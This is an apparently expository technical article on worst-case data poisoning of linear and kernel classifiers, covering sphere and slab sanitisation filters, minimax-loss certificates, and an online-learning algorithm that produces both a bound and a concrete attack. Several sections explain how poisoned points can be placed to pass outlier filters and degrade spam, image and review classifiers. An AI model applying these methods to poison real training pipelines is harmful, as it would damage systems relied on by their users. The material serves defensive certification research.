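# Worst-case data poisoning of linear and kernel classifiers: computing the attacker's best data with convex relaxations

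## Poisoned training data, margin classifiers and outlier filters

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the data, without altering the training program or the finished model, to make the model less accurate or wrong in some way that suits the attacker. The obvious targets are systems that learn from material strangers send in, such as spam filters and malware detectors. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that, for some of these systems, the attacker only has to create a user account.

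*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three kinds of poisoning attack. Indiscriminate attacks raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, targeted attacks make the model misjudge particular inputs, and backdoor attacks train the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. Worst-case calculations for linear and kernel classifiers deal with indiscriminate attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues liken these to denial of service, because the attacker wants to make the classifier useless to everybody and does not care which mistakes it makes.

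Much poisoning research either proposes an attack and measures the damage, or proposes a defence and tests it against known attacks. Neither kind of experiment establishes the largest possible damage, because an untried attack might do more. Researchers can bound the largest possible damage for some simple classifiers, but only after specifying exactly what the attacker and defender can do.

### The game

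In Steinhardt and colleagues' model of data poisoning, n clean training points are drawn at random, each an input x with a label y of +1 or −1. The attacker sees these points and adds εn points of any kind. The defender receives the mixture without knowing which points are poisoned, removes any that look suspicious, and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier is then tested on fresh clean data, where the attacker wants it to perform as badly as possible. Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points, so with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 30 points to make 1,030.

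The attacker can add points but cannot alter or remove existing ones. This matches many systems, which continually receive new data such as reviews, user feedback and insurance claims. Changing an old record would require breaking into the database.

The attacker also knows the clean data, the learning algorithm and the filter. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, concede that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, though an attacker can often collect a substitute sample from the same source. One reason to assume full knowledge is the old security rule that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Another is that if an all-knowing attacker cannot push the error above some level, a less informed one cannot either. However, a successful attack under full knowledge is much stronger evidence that the defence has a weakness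 than that a real outsider would find it.

### Margins, losses and kernels

A linear classifier has a vector θ with one weight for each feature of the input x, and it predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. The weight on a constant feature equal to 1 serves as the intercept. The margin of a point x with label y = ±1 is y⟨θ, x⟩. It is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the point lies further on the correct side of the boundary.

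Training minimises a loss that depends on the margin, y⟨θ, x⟩. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), so a point with margin 2 has zero loss, a point with margin 0.5 has loss 0.5, and a point on the wrong side with margin −1 has loss 2. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises this loss. Logistic regression instead uses log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)), a smooth curve of similar shape that never reaches zero. Both losses grow roughly in proportion to how far a misclassified point is on the wrong side, so a single poisoned point placed far enough away can outweigh a great many ordinary ones.

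Learners usually add regularisation, which limits large weights through either a penalty λ‖θ‖² added to the loss or a cap on the length of θ. The penalty makes the training objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) shows this for the logistic loss. A strongly convex objective has exactly one minimum, so a given training set leads to exactly one model.

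Many datasets have no good straight boundary between classes. A kernel classifier handles these with a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of x and x′ after both are mapped to a richer set of features. The radial basis function kernel, for example, falls off exponentially with the squared distance between the two inputs. The classifier's output at x is a weighted sum of the values k(xᵢ, x) over the training points xᵢ, plus a constant, so neither training nor prediction has to compute the richer features. Training needs only the labels and the Gram matrix, which contains the kernel value, or the plain inner product in the linear case, for every pair of training points.

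### The filters

If a defender trains on all the data, a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The defender therefore uses a filter to remove suspicious points before training, a step called data sanitization. A filter can be described by its feasible set F, the set of labelled points it would let through.

Two filters recur throughout the work on this problem. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centroids, that is, the average inputs, of the positive and negative class. The sphere filter keeps a point with a positive label if

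‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r₊,

and the slab filter keeps it if

|⟨x − μ₊, μ₊ − μ₋⟩| ≤ s₊.

For negative labels, the two signs are swapped. The sphere filter measures a point's full distance from the centroid, while the slab filter measures only its displacement along the line between the centroids and keeps the points between two parallel planes. The threshold s₊ is the permitted displacement along this line multiplied by the distance between the centroids, because the formula does not divide by that distance. The defender sets the thresholds from the data, for instance so that 30% of the points fall outside.

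Each filter has a weakness. If the centroids are closer together than the sphere's radius, a point can lie beyond the opposite centroid and still pass the sphere filter. The slab filter rules this out when its threshold is tight, but it doesn't limit movement at right angles to the line through the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues use the two filters together.

How well a filter resists poisoning depends greatly on where its centroids come from. A fixed filter is one that the poisoned data cannot change. A defender could use a fixed filter such as a list of permitted words for text documents. An oracle filter is also fixed, but it relies on the true class centroids, which are unknown in practice. It is useful as a benchmark, because a dataset that an attack can defeat even under an oracle filter is very vulnerable. A data-dependent filter estimates its centroids or thresholds from the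 training data, including the poison. Defenders can build such filters, but the attacker can use some of the poison to shift the centroids and so change which points the filter removes.

Most of the experiments use four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points (n) | Features (d) | Test error of an SVM on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
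| Dogfish | photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | spam or ordinary e-mail | 4,137 | about 5,100 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

The MNIST features are pixel values, and the Dogfish features are outputs of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. In the two text datasets, each feature stands for one word. A genuine document cannot contain a word 0.4 times, so the attacker must use whole-number values, a constraint that does not apply to the image features. At ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 54 images to Dogfish and 750 reviews to IMDB.

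### Convex problems, relaxations and semidefinite programs

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two points on it. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set, and every local minimum of such a problem is global. Hyper-Textbook's *Local and global optima in convex optimization* proves this in a few lines. If a better point existed, a small step towards it along the connecting segment would lower the function, so the starting point would not be a local minimum. Training an SVM or a logistic regression is a convex problem, because for fixed data the loss is convex in θ. This convexity does not carry over to the attacker's problem, because the attacker chooses x while the learner chooses θ, and the margin multiplies the two.

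A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one by loosening its constraints. For example, a maximisation over whole numbers can be relaxed to allow fractions as well. Every original candidate is still available, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the old one, though the solution that reaches it may not be valid for the original problem. Moreira Costa and colleagues let their attacker choose any value between 0 and 1 for features that actually take only discrete values. The resulting points may not be realisable, but the highest training loss over this larger set is still an upper bound on the loss that realisable points could cause.

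A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996) describes it in terms of a symmetric matrix whose entries are linear functions of some variables, plus constants. The goal is to make another linear function of those variables as small as possible while keeping the matrix positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. SDPs are much more general than linear programs and not much harder to solve. They suit geometric problems because a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is the Gram matrix (the matrix of inner products) of some set of vectors in a space of high enough dimension. For two unit vectors with inner product t, the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and t off it, and it is positive semidefinite when −1 ≤ t ≤ 1, the range of a cosine. Squared distances are linear in the entries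 of a Gram matrix: ‖x − μ‖² = ⟨x, x⟩ − 2⟨x, μ⟩ + ⟨μ, μ⟩. A sphere constraint on a point in thousands of dimensions therefore becomes one linear condition on a few entries of a small matrix.

### The attacker's exact problem

Write C for the clean training set and P for the set of poisoned points. The attacker's problem is to

maximise, over all sets P of εn points, the test loss of θ̂,

where θ̂ minimises, over θ, the training loss on (C ∪ P) ∩ F.

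Finding the attacker's best data is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation among its constraints. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) put training-set attacks in general into this form. They noted that bilevel problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them in reasonable time.

Bilevel problems are hard even when both levels are linear. Deciding whether the upper level can reach a given value is then NP-complete, and *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) proves that this holds even with a single upper-level variable and every variable between 0 and 1. An older result cited there shows that checking whether a given point is locally optimal is also NP-hard. For polynomial objectives, *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel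 programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. A convex learner removes this extra level of difficulty, because the attacker can train the model on any given poisoned set and measure the damage, but finding the best poisoned set is still hard.

These theorems are about the worst members of large families. A particular SVM on a particular dataset might be easier, but experience so far is not encouraging. Moreira Costa and colleagues took regularised logistic regression with no filter, fixed the labels of the poisoned points in advance, and looked for the features that maximise the loss on the clean training data. Because the learner's minimum is unique, they could replace the inner minimisation exactly with the condition that the gradient of the learner's objective is zero. They then gave the problem to SCIP, a solver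 that can in principle certify a global optimum, in four formulations, on eight datasets and with four poisoned fractions from 5% to 20%. None of the 128 runs certified an optimum within the one-hour limit. On the smallest instance, with about 64 training points and 3 poisoned ones, the best attack found reached a loss of 33.4, while the solver could only show that no attack exceeds 36.4, a gap of 9%. Across all instances, the better formulations left gaps of about 4% to 78%.

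### Gradient attacks

Most attacks have fallen short of the optimum. The simplest attack copies clean points and flips their labels. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues also moved the poisoned point. They start from a clean point with its label flipped and compute how the trained SVM would change if the point shifted slightly. They can do this by differentiating through the learner's optimum, because the SVM's solution varies smoothly with the point as long as no training point changes its role, for instance by starting or ceasing to lie exactly on the margin. This gives the direction in which the hinge loss on a separate validation set rises fastest. They move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction, retrain the SVM, and repeat until the loss stops rising. The method also works with kernels.

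The experiments used pairs of MNIST digits with 100 training images. In the runs shown, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error after the label flip alone. That one image was 1% of the training data, and no filter was used.

Xiao and co-workers extended the idea in 2015, using gradient ascent against methods that select features, such as the LASSO, and testing the attack on malware detection in PDF files. Mei and Zhu also extended it. They gave the attacker a target model and a penalty for changing the data, replaced the learner's problem with its optimality conditions, and followed the gradient. In one test they altered a dataset of 1,600 wines so that an SVM would rate quality almost entirely by alcohol content. The total change to the data, on their measure, was 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each point separately. They described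 the attacker's objective in the SVM case as convex, but have since said that this was incorrect, according to a footnote by Steinhardt and colleagues. Without convexity, gradient steps may reach only a local optimum, although the paper's title refers to optimal attacks.

Local methods such as gradient ascent give no information about how far their solution is from the best one, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization*, and this limits what a defender can learn from gradient attacks. An attack that does great damage shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but one that does little may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the search started in the wrong place. When Steinhardt and colleagues ran a gradient attack against the combined sphere and slab oracle filter, it appeared to get stuck in local optima and did significantly less damage than another attack that passed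 the same filter. A defender who had tried only gradient attacks would have been too confident. Ruling out more damaging attacks requires an upper bound on the damage. Steinhardt and colleagues obtained one by replacing the exact bilevel problem with the minimax loss, which convex optimisation can bound from above.

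## Replacing test error with a minimax training loss

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it very challenging to estimate the highest test error that an attacker can cause on benchmark datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this worst-case test error with the minimax loss M through a series of steps, some of which are strict inequalities and some only approximations.

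### From error rate to hinge loss

A misclassified point has a margin of zero or less, so its hinge loss is at least 1, and the hinge loss of any other point is at least 0. The average hinge loss on test data is therefore at least the error rate, so an upper bound of 0.07 on the test loss means the test error is at most 7%. The average logistic loss divided by log 2, its value at margin zero, is also at least the error rate.

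The bound can be loose. If every test point had margin 0.5, the average hinge loss would be 0.5 and the error rate zero. When Steinhardt and colleagues attacked MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3 under a data-dependent filter, the test hinge loss reached 0.69 and the error rate 40%. On Dogfish the figures were 0.59 and 22%. M also cannot exceed 1 + ε, because the learner can always choose θ = 0, which has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every point. A value of M near 1 gives no useful limit on the error rate.

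Loss can also rise while accuracy barely changes. When Moreira Costa and colleagues raised the poisoned fraction from 5% to 20% on the spam dataset Spambase, the total logistic loss on the clean training data rose from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed between 26 and 27 percentage points.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that the attacker's power comes from the learner's use of a convex loss. If the learner could directly minimise the number of training mistakes, it would never choose a model that makes over εn more mistakes on the clean data than the best clean model, because that best model makes at most εn mistakes on the εn poisoned points. Poison amounting to 3% of the clean data could then add at most 3 percentage points to the clean training error. The hinge loss has no such limit,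 because one distant point can have an enormous loss. Learners use it anyway because minimising the number of mistakes is computationally hard, even approximately.

### The chain of replacements

Write T(θ) for the test loss of a model θ, meaning its expected loss on a fresh clean point, and L(θ; S) for the sum of its losses over a set S. Let θ̂ be the model that the learner actually obtains by training on whatever passes the filter. Let θ̃ be the model it would obtain if the filter deleted poisoned points but kept every clean one. The chain is then

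max T(θ̂)

≈ max (1/n) L(θ̂; C)

≤ max (1/n) L(θ̂; C ∪ (P ∩ F))

≈ max (1/n) L(θ̃; C ∪ (P ∩ F)) = M,

where each maximum is over the attacker's choice of εn points P. By definition, θ̃ minimises the loss on the set in the last line. The attacker also gains nothing from points outside the feasible set F, so the last line is the same as

M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ ∈ Θ of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P).

Here Θ is the set of models the learner may choose, for instance all θ of length at most ρ. The sum covers (1 + ε)n points but the divisor is n, so M is the average clean loss plus ε times the average loss on the poison.

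### Test loss and clean training loss

For a model fixed in advance, the average loss on a large clean sample is close to the test loss by the law of large numbers. That argument fails here because the attacker sees the clean sample before steering the learner to a model. The attacker might find a rare model that does well on this sample and badly on fresh data. Ruling this out requires a uniform convergence bound, which holds for all models in Θ at once.

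Steinhardt and colleagues take theirs from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data, every θ of length at most ρ satisfies

T(θ) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; C) + ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)).

R is the largest norm of any input x, n is the number of clean training points, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails because the clean sample is unrepresentative. The product ρR is the largest score |⟨θ, x⟩| that any allowed model can give any input. The term with √(4/n) reflects how well models in Θ can fit random labels, and the second term accounts for an unlucky sample. For the hinge loss, the factor in front of the second term should strictly be 1 + ρR, the highest value that loss can take. The number of features does not appear in the bound, which matters for datasets with many features, such as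 IMDB.

Dogfish shows why the limit on ‖θ‖ is necessary. It has 248 more features than clean training images, so at least 248 independent directions in feature space are orthogonal to every clean training image, and a weight along one of them has no effect on the clean training loss. The attacker copies a clean image, gives it the wrong label and shifts it slightly in such a direction. Without a limit on ‖θ‖, the learner can fit both the original and the copy by putting a huge weight on the tiny shift. The training loss stays low on both clean and poisoned data, but new images generally have a small component in that direction, and the huge weight makes their predictions unreliable. M would not reflect this damage. Capping ‖θ‖ at ρ prevents the learner from using such a weight. More generally, under this cap, any attack that raises the test loss by more than the bound's error term must also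 raise the clean training loss, which M includes.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 0.028 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.076 for Dogfish. For any point to reach a margin of 1, ρR must be at least 1, and if it were 10, the error terms would be 0.28 and 0.76. The upper bounds on M that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for these datasets under the oracle filter are below 0.1, even at ε = 0.3. They use the theorem to justify treating the two losses as close, but do not add its error term to their bounds. The real difference between the losses may be much smaller than the error term, since the theorem covers every distribution and every allowed model. But if the losses do differ, the test loss is likely to be higher, which would make the bound too low.

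An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that strong attacks do not rely on overfitting in practice. They built attacks on Enron for a learner with regularisation strength λ = 0.09, then varied the learner's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the sphere filter, test error generally rose with λ, whereas an attack that relied on overfitting should have weakened, because regularisation reduces overfitting. They attribute the rise to a heavily regularised model having more trouble fitting the poison and the clean data together. The same trade-off appears in the definition of M. A smaller ρ brings training and test loss closer together but leaves the learner fewer models to choose from, so M can only stay the same or rise.

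Training loss can replace test loss only if the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data. The replacement therefore suits indiscriminate attacks but not attacks that target particular inputs.

### The loss on the poison itself

Because no loss is negative, the clean loss plus the poison's loss is always an upper bound on the clean loss. The gap is ε times the average loss on the poison, so it is small when the model fits the poison well and grows as the fit worsens.

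Suppose the learner has two candidate models. The first has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of 4 on every poisoned point, and the second has a clean loss of 0.30 and fits the poison perfectly. At ε = 0.03, the combined losses are 0.05 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.17 and 0.30, so the learner picks the first model. The attack has raised the combined loss to 0.17 without harming clean accuracy. At ε = 0.10, the combined losses are 0.45 and 0.30, so the learner picks the second model, which has the higher clean loss. The two combined losses are equal at ε = 0.0625.

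Steinhardt and colleagues saw this pattern on the two image datasets. Except at small ε, the model fitted the poison almost perfectly, and its clean loss nearly matched the upper bound. M is therefore most likely to overestimate the damage when the poisoned fraction is small. In that case, an attacker who only maximises the combined loss may waste the poison on points that the learner never fits and that a filter based on training loss would catch.

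### Clean points that the filter deletes

A real filter also removes some clean points. At the thresholds Steinhardt and colleagues use, each filter removes about 30% of them. Their definition of M keeps all clean points in training, which they consider harmless as long as the filter is not aggressive enough to remove important points.

For any given poison, θ̃ has the lowest loss on the full clean data plus the surviving poison, so θ̂ has at least as high a loss on that set. Replacing θ̂ with θ̃ can therefore only lower the figure, which is unsafe because it can understate the attack's damage. The drop is limited because the real model θ̂ has the lowest loss on the points that the filter kept, so it can have a higher overall loss than θ̃ only because of the clean points that the filter deleted. If the filter deletes 30% of the clean data and the average loss on those points is 0.2 higher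 under θ̂ than under θ̃, this step lowers the figure by at most 0.06.

If the filter is data-dependent, the attacker can also influence which clean points it deletes. Koh and colleagues assume in their attacks that no clean points are lost. They note that this favours the defender, because an attacker might place poison so that the filter removes particularly good clean points and leaves the learner with a bad model. This could happen even if the surviving poison had little effect on training. Steinhardt and colleagues also keep every clean point in their calculation for data-dependent filters, so their bound for these filters does not cover this kind of attack.

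### One function for attacker and learner

These replacements make the problem much easier to solve. In the exact bilevel problem, the attacker maximises the test loss while the learner minimises the training loss. A defender who finds a model with low test loss learns nothing about the worst case, because the learner will choose the model with the lowest training loss, which may have a far higher test loss.

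In the definition of M, the attacker maximises the same function that the learner minimises. Koh and colleagues describe this as turning a bilevel problem into a saddle-point problem. Now any model θ is informative. The learner can always choose θ, so its minimum is never higher than the loss of θ, and

M ≤ max over P ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P).

Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point contributes to the sum independently, so the worst attack puts every poisoned point where the loss is highest. The right-hand side is then the upper bound U(θ), which is the clean loss of θ plus ε times the highest loss of any feasible point. A defender can minimize this bound over θ, which is a convex problem. Training on the poisoned data from any concrete attack and recording the combined loss gives a lower bound on M.

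Moreira Costa and colleagues kept the clean training loss as the attacker's objective. They therefore did not have to include the loss on the poisoned points, but they still had to solve the bilevel problem, and their solver could not finish it.

M also relies on the learner reaching the minimum, which a convex loss makes possible. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that with a non-convex loss, an attacker could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, where the loss might exceed any bound on M.

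### An approximate certificate for the design stage

A certificate is a computed bound that, under stated assumptions, no attack within a stated threat model can exceed. An upper bound on M is only an approximate certificate for the test loss, because it can be too low if the training and test data differ or the filter removes clean points. A small bound is good evidence of robustness when the clean sample is large and the filter is mild. A large bound may reflect poison that the model never fits, or the amount by which hinge loss exceeds classification error, so showing that a classifier is vulnerable requires training it on a concrete attack and counting its test mistakes.

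The calculation also needs the clean data, which the operator of a deployed system cannot separate from the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present their bounds as a way to assess defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. For example, someone designing a filter for an image classifier could test it on several known image datasets before using it on data from strangers.

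A theorem by Suya and colleagues gives some reason to expect such results to carry over to new data. For a fixed set of permissible points, they compare the optimal attack on a finite clean sample with the optimal attack on the underlying distribution. The two attacks cause nearly the same test error when the sample is large, provided that the loss is strongly convex, the models satisfy uniform convergence, and the test error changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Under these conditions, two large clean samples from the same distribution should be about equally vulnerable. The theorem is about test error, not M, and it does not apply if the deployed system's data come from a different distribution than the benchmark.

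## Computing the bound and a matching attack against a fixed filter

Any model θ gives an upper bound U(θ) on the minimax loss M, but a badly chosen θ, such as θ = 0, gives a useless one. The defender wants the θ with the lowest U(θ). For a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues search for it with a short iterative algorithm that also produces a concrete attack. The difference between the bound and the attack's loss shows how accurate the bound is.

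### Swapping the order of play

In the definition of M, the attacker places the poison first and the learner then picks the best model for it. Minimising U(θ) reverses the order, so that the learner commits to a model and the attacker responds to it:

M = max over P ⊆ F of min over θ ∈ Θ of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P)

≤ min over θ ∈ Θ of max over P ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P) = min over θ ∈ Θ of U(θ),

where

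U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

and ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of θ on a single point. The inequality holds because moving second is never a disadvantage, a fact known as weak duality.

The order of play matters in some games, such as matching pennies, where a player who sees the other's coin before choosing always wins. *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* proves that the order makes no difference when both players choose from closed, bounded convex sets and the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. The learner's side of the poisoning game meets these conditions. The attacker's side does too if the attacker can divide the poison among feasible points in any proportions, because the total loss is linear in those proportions. A real attacker has only εn whole points and can only approximate the best division,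 so the order may still make a small difference.

Minimising U(θ) is a convex problem because both of its terms are convex in θ. The clean loss is a sum of convex functions. The highest poison loss is also convex because, for a model partway between θ₁ and θ₂, the worst feasible point's loss is at most the weighted average of its losses under θ₁ and θ₂, and each of those is at most the highest poison loss under the same model. This holds for any F, such as a ball, a finite list of points or a set of whole-number word counts. The shape of F only affects how hard it is to find the worst point for a given θ.

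### The algorithm

The inputs are the clean data, the feasible set F, the poisoned fraction ε, a cap ρ on the length of θ, and a step size η. The algorithm starts with θ = 0, a running total z = 0, a divisor λ = 1/η and a best bound U* = ∞. It then runs for εn rounds, one for each point the attacker may add. Each round has five steps:

1. Find the feasible point (x, y) with the highest loss under the current θ.
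2. Compute U(θ), the clean loss of θ plus ε times the loss of that point, and lower U* to this value if it is smaller.
3. Compute the gradient g of (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε ℓ(θ; x, y) with respect to θ, holding the point fixed.
4. Subtract g from z, raise λ to ‖z‖/ρ if it is below that, and set θ = z/λ.
5. Add (x, y) to the attack.

If the new θ is no longer than ρ, step 4 is ordinary gradient descent, because θ moves by −ηg. If it would be longer, the larger λ shrinks it back to length ρ. For the hinge loss, every clean point with a margin below 1 contributes −yx/n to the gradient, and the poisoned point contributes −εyx if its margin is below 1. Each step therefore improves the model's fit to the points it fits badly, as though all εn poisoned points were at the worst location. The next round computes the worst point for the updated model.

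U* is a valid upper bound on M after any number of rounds, because every U(θ) is at least M. But step 1 must find the true maximum or overestimate it. If a solver stopped at a less harmful point, the recorded value could fall below M. A defender who only wants the bound can run more than εn rounds, since the limit only ensures that the attack has the right number of points.

One run also gives bounds for other poisoned fractions. For a fixed θ, U(θ) is linear in ε, with the clean loss as its intercept and the highest feasible loss as its slope. A model found at ε = 0.1 therefore gives a valid bound at ε = 0.2, though usually not the tightest one.

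The first few attack points can be poor. At θ = 0 all feasible points have the same loss, so the first choice is arbitrary. When Koh and colleagues reused the algorithm, they ran it for a burn-in period before keeping any points.

### Why the attack nearly matches the bound

Let P be the finished attack and θ̃ the model that the learner obtains by training on C ∪ P. Then

(1/n) L(θ̃; C ∪ P) ≤ M ≤ U*.

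The first inequality holds because P is one of the attacks over which M takes the maximum. A NIPS 2017 reviewer initially doubted it because P need not be part of an optimal solution to the game. After the authors replied, the reviewer agreed that the inequality does not require this.

The difference between U* and the attack's loss is the duality gap. Steinhardt and colleagues bound it with a quantity from online learning, the study of learners who make repeated decisions. In each round t of an online learning problem, the learner chooses a model θₜ, then sees a loss function fₜ and pays fₜ(θₜ). The regret after T rounds is the total that the learner paid minus the total for the best single model in hindsight:

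Regret(T) = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min over θ ∈ Θ of Σ fₜ(θ).

Their proposition is that, for T = εn,

U* − (1/n) L(θ̃; C ∪ P) ≤ Regret(T)/T.

The proof is short. Let θₜ be the model at the start of round t, let (xₜ, yₜ) be the worst feasible point against it, and define

fₜ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ).

Since (xₜ, yₜ) is the worst point for θₜ, fₜ(θₜ) = U(θₜ). For any fixed θ, averaging fₜ(θ) over the εn rounds gives

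(1/n) L(θ; C) + (ε/εn) Σ ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ) = (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P),

which is the combined loss of θ on the clean data and the finished attack. By definition, θ̃ minimises this. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives

Regret(T)/T = (average of U(θₜ)) − (1/n) L(θ̃; C ∪ P).

U* is the lowest of the values U(θₜ), so it is at most their average, and the proposition follows.

*Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves a related result, that the duality gap in a family of two-player zero-sum games is at most the sum of both players' average regrets. In the poisoning game, the attacker sees the current model and responds with the worst possible point in every round, so the attacker's regret is never positive and the learner's average regret alone bounds the gap.

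### How quickly the gap shrinks

If the average regret falls towards zero as T grows, the gap does too. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that gradient descent with a suitable, shrinking step size has a regret of at most

(3/2) G D √T,

where G is the greatest length of any gradient and D is the greatest distance between two allowed models, here 2ρ. The average regret then falls in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee holds even when an adversary picks each loss function after seeing the learner's model, as the attacker does in the poisoning game. No algorithm can improve on the order √T for every sequence of convex losses.

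Steinhardt and colleagues use a variant with an adaptive divisor λ, so this theorem does not cover it directly. They state a separate bound and omit its proof:

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖gₜ‖²/(2λₜ).

Since λₜ is always at least 1/η, the sum is at most ηTG²/2. Choosing η = ρ/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and the average regret is then at most ρG/√T.

The regret can fall faster if the cap on ‖θ‖ binds. If the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction, because a longer θ would always lower the loss, the length of z and λₜ both grow in proportion to t. The sum of 1/λₜ then grows only like log T, so with a constant step size the average regret is of order log T/T.

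*Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (Huang, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric explanation for this kind of speed-up when the losses are linear and the learner always picks the best model for all past losses. When the cap binds, Steinhardt and colleagues' update does the same with linear approximations of the losses, because θ = ρz/‖z‖ is the best model of length ρ for the accumulated gradients. After t rounds, one more gradient turns z by an angle of order 1/t. Near the best point on a curved surface, a small angular error raises the average loss by only about its square, 1/t². Over t rounds the total loss rises by about t × 1/t² = 1/t, so round t adds about 1/t to the regret, and these terms sum to about log T. For a ball of radius ρ, the paper proves that the regret is at most (2ρG²/c)(1 + log T), where c is the shortest length that the average gradient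 reaches. The bound is useless when c is near zero, which happens when the best model is inside the ball and the gradients cancel out.

For Dogfish at ε = 0.03, T is 54, so 1/√T is 0.14 and log T/T is 0.07. For MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3, T is 3,902, and the same terms are 0.016 and 0.002. The constants multiplying these terms could make the guarantees several times weaker, but this matters little because the defender can train on the finished attack and measure the gap directly. The theory explains why the gap should be small, but the bound on a particular dataset does not depend on the theory.

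*Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (Abernethy, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reports that in some games, algorithms that try to predict the opponent's next move can reach a faster rate of 1/T, and that some games with additional curvature allow even faster convergence. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so results that require a curved loss do not apply to it directly.

### Finding the worst feasible point

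Step 1 of the algorithm maximises the hinge loss over F. The hinge loss never rises as the margin y⟨θ, x⟩ grows, so the attacker can minimise the margin for each of the two labels and keep the point with the higher loss. For a fixed θ and label, the margin is a linear function of x. The same reduction works for the logistic loss and other losses that fall as the margin grows.

If the sphere filter is the only filter, the answer is a formula. A point with label y must lie within distance r of the centroid μ_y. The margin falls fastest in the direction −yθ, so the worst point is

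x = μ_y − y r θ/‖θ‖,

and its loss, when positive, is

1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r‖θ‖.

The first two terms are the loss of a point at the centroid, and the last is what the attacker gains by moving that point a distance r in the worst direction. U(θ) multiplies this gain by ε, so the attack acts like an extra norm penalty εr‖θ‖ on the model. Larger weights let the attacker add more loss. If the model has an intercept, the norm excludes its weight, since the attacker cannot change a constant feature.

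*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines (2008)* had already shown, in a similar result, that training an SVM with a norm penalty is equivalent to training it against an adversary who shifts the training points. The penalty weight sets the total distance of the shifts. In the poisoning problem, the attacker adds εn points and moves each one a distance r from its centroid, so the total distance is εnr. Dividing by n gives the penalty weight εr.

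With the slab filter added, the problem for each label becomes

minimise y⟨θ, x⟩

subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_₋y⟩| ≤ s_y,

where μ_₋y is the centroid of the other class. It has one quadratic constraint and two linear ones. Steinhardt and colleagues call it a quadratic program and solve it with standard software.

The geometry is simpler than the number of features suggests. Only movement along θ or along the line between the centroids affects the margin or the slab constraint, and movement in any other direction wastes part of the allowed radius. The search therefore takes place in a two-dimensional plane, on a disc with two opposite edges cut off. Let h be the slab's permitted displacement, s_y divided by the distance between the centroids. Split θ into a part of length a along the line between the centroids and a part of length b at right angles to it. If the sphere's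 worst point lies inside the slab, it is still the solution. Otherwise the attacker moves by h along the line and uses the rest of the radius at right angles, and the worst loss is

1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + ha + b√(r_y² − h²).

A tight slab therefore greatly reduces the attacker's gain from weights along the line between the centroids, but hardly affects the gain from weights at right angles to it. The learner can respond by keeping b small, if it can still classify the clean data well.

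### A one-dimensional example

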